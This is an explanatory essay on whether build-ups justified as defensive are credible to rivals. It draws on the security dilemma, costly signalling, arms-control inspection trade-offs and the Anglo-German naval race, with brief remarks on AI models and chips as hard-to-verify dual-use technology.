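# Are safety-justified build-ups credible to rivals, and do they provoke counter-builds?

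## Why a defensive purpose is hard to prove

States and companies often acquire a dangerous capability and say they want it only for protection. Governments have said this about battleships, missile interceptors and germ laboratories, and AI companies now say it about the most capable AI models. The claim behind such a safety-justified build-up may be true, but rivals, the states or companies that would lose if it were false, have to decide whether to believe it. If they don't, they may respond with a counter-build, acquiring the capability themselves or acquiring it sooner than they had planned. A counter-build can leave everyone less safe, including the party that first sought the capability only for protection.

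At Senate hearings in 1949 on the treaty that created NATO, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty threatened nobody except an armed aggressor. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible to describe any country that felt threatened: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis (1978) uses this exchange in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to illustrate a mistake. Acheson knew what the West intended and assumed that Moscow knew it too, so he took any Soviet objection as an admission of aggressive intent. He overlooked that a Soviet leader who feared attack would also have objected, probably in the same words.

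### The security dilemma

The German scholar John Herz named this problem the "security dilemma" in 1950. The steps that make one party safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament at about the same time and attributed it to fear and human sinfulness. Herz, and later the American political scientist Robert Jervis, attributed it to anarchy, meaning the absence of an authority above states to enforce their promises.

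Jervis points out that people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but criminals, but states have few equivalents. A navy large enough to protect a country's own shipping can also cut off another country's. In a British army memorandum of 1903, an officer considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one as well. He reasoned that if Britain built alone, it would gain a "defensive advantage", and if Russia built alone, it would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, the two railways would cancel out and Britain would have spent the money for nothing. He concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither side builds, and he seems not to have noticed that he had called a railway defensive when it was British and offensive when it was Russian.

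In Jervis's account, how severe the security dilemma is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on how well an outsider can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one by looking at it (distinguishability). Combining these two factors gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | "Doubly dangerous". Peaceful states buy what aggressors buy, and striking first pays. Closest case: Europe before 1914. | The dilemma operates, but more weakly, because new arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from a rival's. Closest to most of history. |
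| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can show what they are by what they buy, and an attacker's purchases give warning. Hypothetical case: both sides rely on missile submarines, and both can hunt submarines well. | "Doubly stable". Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Jervis thinks Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century belonged in the doubly stable world, since trenches and fortifications would have protected everybody. But its leaders believed that the attacker had the advantage, and they acted as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world. A rival's beliefs about military technology can therefore matter more than the technology itself.

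A state can prove a defensive purpose by its choice of equipment only in the bottom row, where offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, and it is unclear how often that is the case. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon counts as offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, although such missiles seem harmless because they can be used only when enemy planes arrive. Fortresses can also help an aggressor. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister explained in 1936 that once Hitler's fortresses kept France from entering Germany from the west, the countries of central Europe would start to rethink their foreign policies. Jervis still thinks the distinction has meaning. He sides with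 the British foreign secretary Sir John Simon, who argued that some cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred. A state with fixed guns, a line of forts and only a small army to man them, for example, poses little threat to others.

When rivals can't infer a state's purpose from the kind of weapons it builds, they may learn more from the quantity. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack it successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was right to infer from the quantity of German arms that they were not just for defence. But the same inference can be wrong, because a state that builds more than it seems to need may be frightened rather than greedy. A rival that treats such a state as an aggressor will frighten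 it further.

### Spirals and deterrence

Any build-up can therefore be read in two ways, which call for opposite responses. On the spiral reading, both sides would be content with things as they are, but one arms out of caution, the other arms in return out of fear, and the first takes this as confirmation of its suspicions. The remedy for this spiral, which the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson put into equations, is restraint and reassurance. On the deterrence reading, at least one side wants more than it has and is watching for weakness. Restraint would tempt that side, so the remedy is to arm visibly and early.

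Each reading has led to disaster when applied to the wrong rival. Many in Britain believed that a spiral had caused the First World War, and Jervis argues that this led them to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom fair treatment would satisfy. Their policy would have suited a peaceful Germany, but Germany was not peaceful. So the disagreement is less about how arms races work than about which kind of rival a state is facing, and the build-up does not reveal that.

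Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars whose best-known member is John Mearsheimer, think that searching for an answer is mostly wasted effort. They argue that states can never be sure of each other's intentions, that most weapons serve both attack and defense, and that a prudent state will therefore gather power whatever its rivals say. Part of this is hard to deny, and Jervis himself concedes that leaders cannot bind their successors. Minds change, governments fall, and a state that is satisfied today may not be in ten years, so even perfect knowledge of a rival's present purpose would go out of date.

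The objection does not show that uncertainty must lead a rival to arm. Governments regularly leave themselves open to harm when the odds seem good enough. A rival can hold back if it is confident enough, given the stakes, that the build-up is defensive, and the level of confidence it needs can be expressed as a number.

### What it takes to change a rival's mind

Suppose a rival thinks that a state is either defensive or aggressive and then watches the state do something. Bayes' rule gives the belief it should hold afterwards:

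posterior odds = prior odds × P(act if defensive) ÷ P(act if aggressive)

The odds here are the probability that the state is defensive divided by the probability that it is aggressive. When the state declares peaceful intent, a rival updates these odds by multiplying them by a second fraction, the probability that a defensive state would make the declaration divided by the probability that an aggressive state would. A state gives up nothing by making the declaration, so an aggressive state would make it as readily as a defensive one. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, the second fraction is 1, and the rival's belief doesn't change.

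A real build-up does little better, even an expensive one. Take some invented numbers. The rival starts at 50%, which is odds of 1. Defensive states would undertake this build-up with probability 0.9 and aggressive states with probability 0.95. The odds fall to about 0.95, and the belief that the state is defensive slips from 50% to about 49%. Now take a different act, one that defensive states would perform with probability 0.6 and aggressive states with probability 0.1. The odds rise to 6 and the belief to about 86%. Such an act is a costly signal. The expense as such does not make it one, since a fleet costs a peaceful state as much as it costs an aggressor. What counts is that the act would hurt a state with bad intentions more than it hurts a state with good ones. (Theorists sort these costs into four kinds, according to when the sender pays and whether it can get anything back.)

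Conversely, rivals can infer aggressive intent when a state does something that would be of much use only to an aggressor. In 1906 Britain dismissed a Russian protest about British activities in a district of Persia, saying the district could matter strategically to Russia only if Russia meant to attack or put pressure on the Indian frontier.

Whether the rival arms depends on how confident it is that the state's purpose is defensive and on how much it could lose. Suppose the rival loses 20 by arming and 100 if an aggressor catches it unarmed, and that arming protects it completely. Its expected loss from staying unarmed is 100 times the probability that the state is aggressive, which exceeds 20 when the rival is less than 80% confident that the state's purpose is defensive. It would therefore arm at 49% confidence but not at 86%.

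The rival at 50% was going to arm anyway, so the build-up hardly changed its mind. But a build-up can also provoke through the security dilemma, by raising the damage the state could do if it turned out to be aggressive. If being caught unarmed now means a loss of 200 instead of 100, the confidence a rival needs to stay unarmed rises from 80% to 90%. A rival who was 85% confident of the state's good intentions would have stayed unarmed before, but will now arm without having become any more suspicious. Even the costly signal that brought a doubtful rival to 86% would no longer be enough. At a loss of 1,000 the threshold is 98%, and a rival who starts at 50% would need to see something that defensive states are 49 times as likely to do as aggressive ones, which is true of few acts. The offensive realists' pessimism is most convincing when the loss would be ruinous.

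Jervis makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Americans disagreed about this danger when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Two people could agree entirely about Soviet intentions and still disagree about the programme.

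### The Soviet withdrawals of 1988

A costly signal needs an act that an aggressor would hate to perform, and the Soviet Union announced one on 7 December 1988. In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, Gorbachev said that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. Assault landing and river-crossing units would leave those countries too, with their equipment. He asked for nothing in return. According to the Soviet Mission's English text, published in the Los Angeles Times (1988), the cuts would be made without reference to the arms talks then under way in Vienna.

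The size of the cut was a weaker signal of defensive intent than the choice of units, since any state short of money or men might shed half a million soldiers. An army that means to advance into Western Europe needs tank divisions and river-crossing units at the front, while one that means to hold its ground can spare them more easily. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, a Los Angeles Times commentary, put the withdrawal at more than 40% of the Soviet tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe, but only about 10% of the troops there. It added that the assault units looked especially offensive to NATO. Gorbachev also faced resistance at home. He had overruled military leaders who had repeatedly opposed one-sided cuts, according to *Serious Move on Military Gridlock*, a commentary in the same paper. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, retired as Gorbachev delivered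 the speech in New York, though a Soviet spokesman attributed this to his health.

Washington was slow to draw the conclusion. CIA estimates from before and after the speech show how much it surprised American officials, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, and the incoming administration of George H. W. Bush was reluctant to make even limited moves in response to Gorbachev. Outside government, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* argued that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits and would have struggled to keep more than five million people under arms anyway. It added that the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many troops as the United States after the cut, and that nobody knew yet whether the soldiers who left would come from combat units or construction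 brigades.

These doubts are sensible. If a shortage of recruits would have driven an aggressive Soviet Union to make similar cuts, the cuts do less to distinguish the two types of state. Raising the invented probability for an aggressive state from 0.1 to 0.4 in the formula means the rival's belief climbs from 50% to only 60%, below the 80% at which it would stand down. The objection is stronger for the cut of 500,000 soldiers than for the withdrawal of river-crossing units, which a manpower shortage explains poorly. But in December 1988 all of these cuts were still only promises, and an aggressive state could have made the same promises without withdrawing any units.

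### Why inspection does not settle the matter

A rival would not have to guess at the motives for a build-up if it could inspect it. Jervis expected inspection to ease the security dilemma by giving early warning, even though no inspector can guarantee what a government will want later. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that if monitoring reveals any cheating at once, neither side needs to trust the other, and it no longer matters whether either is secretly ambitious. On this argument, the usual explanation of arms races, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can always prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. A full explanation must also account for why states refuse to admit them.

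Their answer is a formal model with two states. State B might arm. State A might watch B and might respond with an arms race or a war, which the model treats alike because both are expensive ways for A to protect its position. A deal would save both of them these costs, and A can use the savings to reward B for staying unarmed. Where A watches with its own satellites and spies, B keeps the deal only if

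δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is what B gains from being newly armed rather than caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is what B puts at risk. S is the saving from the deal, and B loses its share if the effort succeeds and becomes public, or if A detects it beforehand, which happens with probability τ. The symbol δ discounts the future. The faster B could arm, and the more the new weapon would change the balance of power, the higher τ has to be. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

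If A's own intelligence doesn't reveal enough about whether B is arming, B can let inspectors in. In the model, if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to arm and however slow A's response. But real inspections reveal more than that. For example, a visit to check that a base holds no forbidden missiles also shows how to attack the base. Above a certain level of openness, called the security requirement, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, no deal is possible when A needs more openness than that to tell whether B is arming.

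Iraq is their most painful case because it really had stopped. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use whatever the inspectors saw to help overthrow it, and the United States was indeed trying to organise a coup. American intelligence could not make up for the limits on inspections. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the 1991 war, and parts of its programmes came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002 the American conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was good at hiding things, a lack of evidence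 could not show that it had stopped.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the great powers' arms talks between the world wars and in negotiations throughout the Cold War, when the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count without entering the other's territory. Together with Iraq, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure covers rivalries in which the trade-off sometimes hindered arms control, and nobody can say how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Officials' own documents show that they worried about the trade-off, which is better evidence than a pattern of failed treaties would be.

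Better sensors do not necessarily make a defensive purpose easier to prove. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and artificial intelligence can help a state spy on a rival as well as check its compliance with a treaty. New technology may therefore make transparency riskier for the state being monitored, as well as easier to provide.

### Technology with peaceful uses

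Inspection is even harder when the dangerous capability also has peaceful uses, as almost every military technology does. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts weapons technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from peaceful use, based on the technology's physical appearance, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state could convert it from one use to the other. (Jervis distinguished attack from defence, so a warship that is highly ambiguous in his terms is clearly military by this test.) The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and in civilian life. If it is widespread, an inspector checking on one weapon will also see a great deal else.

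Long-range rockets show how much it matters whether military and civilian equipment look alike. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched its spacecraft on the same boosters and from the same facilities as its missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. Over the next few years missiles went into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on their well-known pads. By the arms talks of the 1970s the United States had stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this more to improved surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it more to the new visible differences between missiles and space rockets. On either account, a deal became possible once each side could tell what the other was doing without inspections.

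Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is easier to inspect. The plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and an American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But reactors are separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so a state can admit inspectors without revealing much else. In 1967 West German officials complained that Soviet inspectors might steal civilian nuclear know-how, but they did not complain of any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. This is about as close as a state comes, in any of these cases, to proving an innocent purpose to a suspicious rival.

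The worst combination, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", is a technology that is embedded everywhere and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Satellites moved into this category during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle would never serve as a weapon but could not find a way to let the Soviets check. Two further rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed. By then American forces relied on satellites for so much that the Reagan administration thought inspection would reveal too much about them.

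The two authors examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, and found the pattern they expected in most of the 29 resulting cases. However, only five cases fall in the dead zone, and the authors classified the cases themselves, so the zone's boundaries are not firm. They expect artificial intelligence to fall in the zone because military and civilian systems will look the same until someone examines their inner workings, and states will refuse to expose algorithms that also run their other forces and their industries. That forecast concerns software. The chips that run it are physical objects, so outsiders can at least try to count them, but a count would not show what their owner was using them for.

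For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead of possession, since outsiders can often see what a state does with a capability they cannot see directly. They admit that a victim could then respond only after the damage. A rival might accept that if it stood to lose little, but if it stood to lose a lot, it would probably refuse and want the capability for itself.

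## The German and British battle fleets, 1898–1914

At the end of the nineteenth century, Germany had a powerful army but a minor navy, while Britain had a small army and the largest navy in the world. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office, set out to build a German battle fleet. The Reichstag, the German parliament, passed his first Navy Law in 1898, which provided for nineteen battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to thirty-eight, to be completed by 1920. Germany published both laws, so anyone could read how many ships it planned to have and roughly when, but the British still spent years arguing about what the ships were for and how fast they were coming.

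### Protection by threat

The Imperial Naval Office's *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft memo on securing Germany against an English attack, sets out the defensive case. Tirpitz's officials argued that Britain depended on its trade, but that raiding it would take cruisers and overseas bases, and Germany would never catch up in either. Britain also had no army able to defend the country if the home fleet lost a battle. A German fleet strong enough to take on the home fleet would therefore keep Germany safe, because Britain would not risk leaving its own coast open. The officials put the German battle fleet at one-third of Britain's strength under the first naval law and two-thirds under the second. They did not expect Britain to outbuild them, since it had so many old ships to replace and had trouble finding sailors.

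This became known as the "risk theory". The historian Lawrence Sondhaus explains the ratio in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. Naval strategists of the time commonly believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning. Beyond safety, Tirpitz expected the fleet to give Germany the leverage to make Britain treat it as a world power, and he wanted no negotiations until the programme was complete. He asked for the ships in stages, because a single request would have offended the Reichstag and provoked a crisis with Britain, and he stayed vague about his final goal.

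Even without the lever, the theory was flawed as reassurance. The fleet could protect Germany only by exposing Britain to invasion, so a British admiral who fully believed the memo would still have had good reason to worry.

The ships' design also suggested that the fleet was aimed at Britain. Protecting colonies and merchant ships in distant oceans requires long-range cruisers, but Germany was building heavily armoured, short-range battleships and basing them across the North Sea from Britain. The 1900 law also required a fleet strong enough to endanger the supremacy of the greatest naval power. The American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan highlighted this principle at the time, and the military history site Weapons and Warfare interprets it as implicitly naming Britain as the main enemy. The memo does give an innocent reason for the short range, which is that Germany had no hope of competing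 overseas, but London could not read the memo and would probably not have been reassured by it.

Tirpitz also had to win public support for the fleet at home. Hurd's *The German Fleet* (1915) describes a press bureau that stirred up hostility to Britain and the United States so that Germans would pay for ships, and argues that this propaganda alarmed other countries more than the Navy Acts did. Hurd was a British writer publishing in wartime, and he wanted to blame Germany. Still, the conflict he describes is real, because a minister who raises money for ships by making taxpayers fear a foreign country cannot easily persuade that country that the ships don't concern it.

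So the British were right that Germany was building against them. That did not show that Germany meant to attack.

### A necessity and a luxury

Britain said that its own, much larger fleet was purely defensive, and British ministers thought this too obvious to need much proof. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, made the argument in the House of Commons on 29 March 1909 (Hansard 1909). He said that however superior the British navy became, it could never threaten Germany's independence, because Britain's army was too small to do anything on German soil unaided. But if Germany had the superior navy as well as its great army, he said, Britain's existence would be at stake.

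Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), put it more bluntly in Glasgow in February 1912, calling the British navy a necessity and the German navy, from some points of view, "more in the nature of a luxury". German newspapers took the word as an insult. The German government replied, as it had for years, that a trading nation with colonies needed a fleet for its own purposes and did not measure it against anybody else's. Grey also reported this view to the Commons, saying the Germans had told him they would not build one ship more if Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts, or one fewer if Britain stopped altogether.

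Neither claim is very convincing. The Naval Office had sized the German fleet as a fraction of the British one, so it did measure its fleet against another country's. Grey's claim depended heavily on the word "unaided", since Britain had an understanding with France, which had a large army. He also left out blockade. Even if the British fleet could not land soldiers in Germany, it could stop German overseas trade, as it later did during the First World War. Grey admitted that many Germans feared a British attack, and called this fear "a most wild apprehension". Unlike him, they did not know that Britain planned no such attack.

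### The scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much more powerful than its predecessors that navies began to count only ships of the new type. Britain's long lead in older battleships lost much of its value, which gave Germany a chance to catch up.

The Liberal government in London nevertheless cut back. Britain had begun four capital ships, the largest class of warship, under its 1905 programme. It began three in each of the next two programmes and planned only two for 1908. Germany passed a law in 1908 that raised its building rate from three capital ships a year to four. British restraint had not slowed Tirpitz, though it was not much of a sacrifice, since Britain already had nine of the new ships built or under construction when Germany had four.

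In the autumn of 1908, Germany promised certain shipyards orders for ships from the 1909 programme. The yards began collecting materials, and the Admiralty found out. Krupp, the German arms manufacturer, had enlarged its works, and the German government was buying unusual amounts of nickel, which is used in guns and armour. Because the navy law guaranteed the money, Tirpitz could in principle start each year's ships months early. On 16 March 1909, Reginald McKenna, then First Lord, told the Commons that Germany would complete thirteen dreadnoughts in 1911 instead of nine, and possibly four more by April 1912, according to a press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The Spectator (1909) reported that he also admitted the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building, although it had recently thought it did.

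| Source of the figure | German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers complete |
|---|---|
| Arthur Balfour, leader of the opposition | 21 by spring 1912 |
| Herbert Asquith, prime minister | 17 by spring 1912 |
| Tirpitz, to a Reichstag committee | 13, late in 1912 |
| Actual number | 9 on 1 April 1912; 13 at the end of the year |

The cabinet had already split over how to respond. McKenna and his admirals first asked for six ships and then for eight, while Churchill and David Lloyd George, who wanted the money for social programmes, insisted on four. The cabinet agreed to build four at once and four more if German building made them necessary. The opposition campaigned on the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait", and in July the Commons authorised the second four by 280 votes to 98.

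The actual figures in the table come from Sondhaus's ship-by-ship list. They leave out the *Blücher*, a hybrid that the British counted and the Germans did not, and the *Prinzregent Luitpold*, which entered service in 1913 although the list has 1912. Tirpitz's number was exactly right. On 1 April 1912, the date that had frightened Parliament, Britain had fifteen such ships to Germany's nine, without counting on any of the four extra ships. By the end of the year Britain had twenty-one to Germany's thirteen, and would have had eighteen without the extra ships.

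Sondhaus concludes that Germany did not accelerate its shipbuilding, but the naval historians Arthur Marder and Peter Padfield think that Tirpitz tried to. German yards gathered materials early for two of the 1909 ships, but they laid only one keel before the financial year began, that of the *Oldenburg*, a month early. Britain had also started a ship early, beginning the *Collingwood* two months before Parliament approved the money. McKenna later claimed that Tirpitz had planned to accelerate and dropped the idea once the British grew suspicious. We cannot tell from the completion dates whether McKenna was right, because a plan abandoned in time would not have changed them.

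### What the British could count

A battleship takes at least two years to build and is hard to hide on a slipway. The British knew how many ships the German law provided for and the official completion dates. In March 1910 the British government read out those dates for six of the newest German ships (Hansard, 1910). Sondhaus's list confirms that the dates were honest. Germany finished none of the six early, and the slowest was about three months late.

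The mountings for the heavy guns took longer to make than the hull or any other part of a battleship. Britain had shown how much time a navy could save by preparing them in advance when it ordered the *Dreadnought*'s mountings about six months before the rest of the materials and then completed the ship in seventeen months. If Krupp stockpiled guns, mountings and armour in its workshops, a dozen hulls could become finished ships with very little warning, because an observer outside the yard would see nothing unusual until late in the process.

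Grey told the Commons that Germany's intention to accelerate shipbuilding was a separate question from its power to do so. Germany had assured him that it would not accelerate and would not have thirteen dreadnoughts until the end of 1912, but it had not told him what kind of ships they would be. Nor did the assurances cover how many turrets Germany might make in advance, or how quickly it might finish the ten ships that would be under construction behind the first thirteen. A year later, the British government still had no official information about the tonnage, speed or guns of the latest eight German ships.

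Grey told the House that he accepted the German declaration in good faith. The opposition member who moved the vote of censure that day also said he did not doubt Germany's sincerity "for a moment", but he still demanded eight ships. He argued that governments change, and that a declaration of intention could become obsolete within a week, while a battleship took longer than that to build. Grey himself had said a few months earlier that in naval affairs there was no half-way house "between complete safety and absolute ruin", and with so much to lose, believing in Germany's present intentions was not enough.

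The German assurance still had some value because it concerned how many ships Germany was building, and a false statement about that would have come to light within a year or two. A false statement about the fleet's purpose might have gone undetected until war began. Grey recognised the value of the assurance, pointing out that no government secretly preparing thirteen ships for 1910 would volunteer a denial.

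Tirpitz left the rumour of acceleration unanswered while he waited to see the final British estimates. He gave his figure of thirteen only on 17 March, the day after the debate opened, and a fuller explanation, sent through his naval attaché in London, arrived on 27 March. By March ministers had already committed themselves in public, and Sondhaus thinks the same denial would have done more good two months earlier.

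### Why the talks failed

On 10 March, Grey had proposed that each country let the other's naval attaché inspect its capital ships under construction. He told the Commons later that month that suspicion would never end if information had to pass from the German Admiralty to the German foreign office, then to the ambassador, then to Grey and finally to the British Admiralty. The two navies had to be able to say that they knew what the other was building. Inspectors in German yards that month would have found the keel of one ship from the 1909 programme, while the British feared there might be four.

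Germany refused. According to Sondhaus, Tirpitz did not mind the British learning how many ships he was building, but he wanted to hide their size and quality, which an officer inspecting the hulls to count them would also see. This is a simple case of the transparency–security trade-off. The secret had military value, since Tirpitz had delayed four of his first thirteen dreadnoughts by more than a year to improve their designs.

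In 1909 the British and German positions on fleet size came surprisingly close. In April the Admiralty gave up the two-power standard, under which the navy had to match the next two largest combined. It now wanted 60% more capital ships than Germany, or sixteen to ten. By November Tirpitz was telling the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that he could accept about fifteen to ten. But in return Bethmann wanted a political agreement that each country would stay neutral if the other was attacked, and the British thought this would wreck their understandings with France and Russia. Britain wanted only a naval deal, which to Germany meant conceding British superiority at sea and getting nothing for it on the continent.

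In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, travelled to Berlin to try again, and the talks broke down over the same exchange. Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a continental war, while Britain would promise only to make no unprovoked attack on Germany. The Kaiser also gave Haldane the text of a new navy bill. It added some ships, but the Admiralty was more alarmed that it would keep far more of the existing fleet manned and ready all year round, so a count of ships would miss most of the change. Hurd says that nearly four-fifths of the ships in northern waters would be kept ready, when the usual practice had been about half. According to The Spectator, Churchill told the Commons a year later that Britain was short of sailors, and needed many more, solely because it was keeping more ships in commission.

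Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to Parliament in March 1912. If Germany built no capital ships for a year, Britain would build none either. He said Germany would give up three ships and Britain five, which was more than Germany could hope to destroy in battle. Neither side would have needed inspectors, since each could see whether the other was laying keels. The Kaiser replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Tirpitz later objected that a year without orders would disrupt the shipyards and that the work would pile up for the year after. The holiday failed mostly because Germany did not like the ratio it would preserve, which favoured Britain, whereas the attaché scheme had failed because of secrets and Haldane's mission because of alliances.

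By March 1913 Britain and Germany hardly disputed the ratio between their fleets. Churchill told the Commons that the two governments practically agreed on it, through a coincidence of opinion and without any bargain. Sondhaus argues that Britain's determination to win the race had made war with Germany inevitable by 1910. That claim is hard to reconcile with how much the naval quarrel had cooled by 1913, and the crisis that led to war in 1914 began in the Balkans.

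### Richardson's equations

The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described the spiral with one equation for each side:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

x and y are what the two sides spend on arms, and the left side of each equation is how fast that spending is changing. k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. The constants g and h represent grievances if positive and goodwill if negative. Spending settles at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the restraint of cost outweighs the reaction to the rival. If kl is greater, spending does not settle and can grow without limit. The table gives three invented examples in which both sides have the same values.

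| Values for each side | What happens |
|---|---|
| k = 1, a = 2, g = 10 | Spending settles at 10 each. If both sides somehow reach 20, each cuts at a rate of 10 a year. |
| k = 2, a = 1, g = 10 | Spending never settles. At 10 each it grows by 20 a year, and at 20 each by 30 a year. |
| k = 2, a = 1, g = −10 | It depends on the start. From 11 each, spending runs away upwards. From 9 each, both sides disarm. |

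Richardson tested the idea on military spending from 1909 to 1913, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. If both sides react alike, adding the two equations gives a straight line, in which the yearly increase in total spending depends only on the total. The total rose from £199 million to £289 million, by £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million in successive years. On Richardson's line, the increase is 0.73 times the amount by which the total exceeds £194 million. Applied to the total midway between each pair of years, the line predicts increases of about £6 million, £12 million, £24 million and £51 million, close to the actual increases.

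The fit is less impressive than it looks. A line with two adjustable numbers passes near four points that curve smoothly upwards, but so would many other formulas. The line also belongs to the third row of the table, so it implies that the four powers would have disarmed if they had spent 3% less in 1909, which is hard to believe. The combined total also hides what each side did. Between 1909 and 1911 France and Russia raised their spending from £115 million to £128 million, while Germany's fell slightly. Germany then accounted for more than half of the final jump, largely because of an army law passed after war broke out in the Balkans. Most important here, Britain is not in the data, so the fit is no evidence about the battle fleets.

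The equations do not fit the fleets well. Britain cut its programme in 1906 and 1908 while Germany was expanding. After Britain ordered eight ships, Tirpitz did not add ships in response. He told a colleague that the navy should hold out and hope for calmer relations, and Germany's yearly programme later fell from four capital ships to two or three. If one side does not react to the other's numbers, its reaction coefficient k is zero, so kl is also zero and the race cannot escalate without limit. Britain did react, and by 1910 Germany could no longer hope to catch up.

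Domestic politics and finance seem to explain much of the rest. Sondhaus maintains that domestic considerations "all but dominated" the British response. Shipbuilding was in a slump, more than half the price of a dreadnought went on wages, and McKenna estimated that one ship kept 7,000 men in full work for two years. Lloyd George paid for the fleet with higher taxes on the rich, which let the Liberals keep their social programmes and set off a constitutional fight with the House of Lords. In Germany, the Conservatives voted down a tax reform meant partly to pay for the navy, and Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow resigned. British planners calculated German shipbuilding capacity but gave too little thought to the limits of the German budget.

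Domestic politics explains well why Britain ordered eight ships in 1909 after wanting only two the year before, but less well why they were battleships for the North Sea. Even the little-navy Liberals, who had every domestic reason to spend nothing extra, offered four because of the German programme. After the war, Tirpitz maintained that his fleet had improved the chances of an acceptable peace with England. *An Abundantly Full Life* (Kircher, 2002) quotes Churchill's answer that every rivet in Tirpitz's ships had united British opinion.

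### The American fleet

The United States was building a battle fleet in the same years. It sent sixteen battleships around the world between 1907 and 1909, and by the summer of 1914 it had ten dreadnoughts in service. Only Britain and Germany had more. The American ships had the range to reach British waters, though the German ships were already close by. Yet Britain did not build against the American fleet. It set its 60% standard of 1909 against German ships only, and in the years before that it had withdrawn most of its warships from American waters. Britain did also respond to dreadnoughts planned by weaker naval powers than the United States. Sondhaus notes that plans for new ones in Italy and Austria-Hungary, both much weaker at sea, helped persuade the government to order the second four ships.

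The British reacted differently to American and German battleships partly because of what they already believed about each country. Since the 1890s Britain and the United States had settled quarrels over Venezuela, a Central American canal and the Alaskan border, mostly because Britain gave way. Few people in London could imagine a war with the Americans, and new American battleships did little to change their minds. Germany, however, was building its battleships during disputes over Morocco and Britain's ties with France, so each new ship seemed to confirm existing British suspicions.

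Geography would have mattered even if Britain had not been suspicious of Germany. If Britain lost a naval battle to Germany, it would face Europe's most efficient army across a narrow sea, whereas the United States was an ocean away and had a small army. In the updating example, suspicion affects the prior odds and geography affects the size of the loss. Both favoured the Americans, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. Britain's conduct in Canada suggests that beliefs mattered a good deal. Canada had a long land border with the United States and Britain could hardly have defended it, yet in these same years Britain handed its last naval fortresses there over to the Canadians.

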